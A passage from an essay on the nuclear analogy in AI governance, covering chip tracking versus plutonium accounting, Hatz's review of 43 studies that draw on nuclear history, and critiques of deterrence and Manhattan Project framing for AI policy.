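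Small errors in counting chips would also matter. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the training run above, just as a 1 per cent error at the plutonium plant could hide enough plutonium for ten bombs. But whoever had the missing chips would still need somewhere to power them, and a new building with its own substation is easier to notice than a few stolen canisters.

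Chips also go out of date. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a stolen stock stays dangerous for thousands of years. A smuggled chip falls behind within a few years, so smugglers have to keep getting new ones. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give the country imposing them time before others catch up, and that it must then decide how to use that time. Gaining time seems a realistic aim for tracking chips as well. Tracking could slow some countries down and make the largest projects visible, but it couldn't keep a determined country out for good.

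### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz thinks critics who list differences between nuclear technology and AI have missed much of what researchers use the comparison for. Her review covers 43 studies in English, which she found by searching academic databases, preprints and the web, then checking reference lists. Each study had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed applying existing international law to particular uses of AI.

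She sorts the studies into four problem areas. Some deal with scientists' and governments' first attempts to control the bomb, some with international security and strategy, including deterrence, and some with international institutions and agreements. A newer group deals with domestic safety regulation and draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs. One study in that group proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set level before they go ahead. Another examines nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits what it must pay and requires it to carry insurance.

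Hatz describes the studies of domestic regulation as quite optimistic. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that domestic AI rules are more urgent than international frameworks and should come first. However, they expect domestic rules to be harder to achieve than Hatz's group does.

Hatz finds the comparison useful in three ways across the four areas. It provides concepts and theories, such as deterrence and stability. It helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, as the Baruch Plan did. It also widens the range of options people will consider, because governments in 1946 seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body. The comparison can be useful in these ways even if AI isn't much like a nuclear weapon, and people can also learn from finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

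This is a good defence of the research, but by its standard the comparison can hardly fail, because even a nuclear policy that doesn't suit AI counts as a useful warning. We also can't learn much about harm from Hatz's method. She selected studies by people who already thought nuclear history had lessons for AI and asked how they used that history, but she didn't examine what happens when governments act on it.

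Borrowed concepts can bring assumptions with them. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, suggests the stability of the Cold War, but the arrangement it describes lacks the secure retaliation that produced that stability. Writers can apply the vocabulary of deterrence to AI even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike, but they can't draw the same conclusions unless they are. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, a point that officials overlook when they call it the next Manhattan Project.

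The nuclear analogy can widen the range of AI policies people consider, but that is not always an improvement. Nuclear history makes it easier to imagine an international inspectorate, but also to imagine bombing another country's data centres, as Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear plants.

Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies, including talk of a new Manhattan Project, are misdirecting AI policy. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack can revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. It is hard to prove that the comparison has caused anyone to race, since the United States and China would probably compete over AI without it, and companies have their own reasons to hurry. The comparison has also inspired proposals to slow down.

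The Manhattan Project is an especially misleading example for a government deciding whether to race. People remember that the United States built the bomb first, but are less likely to remember that Germany was no longer trying to build one during the last three years of the race.
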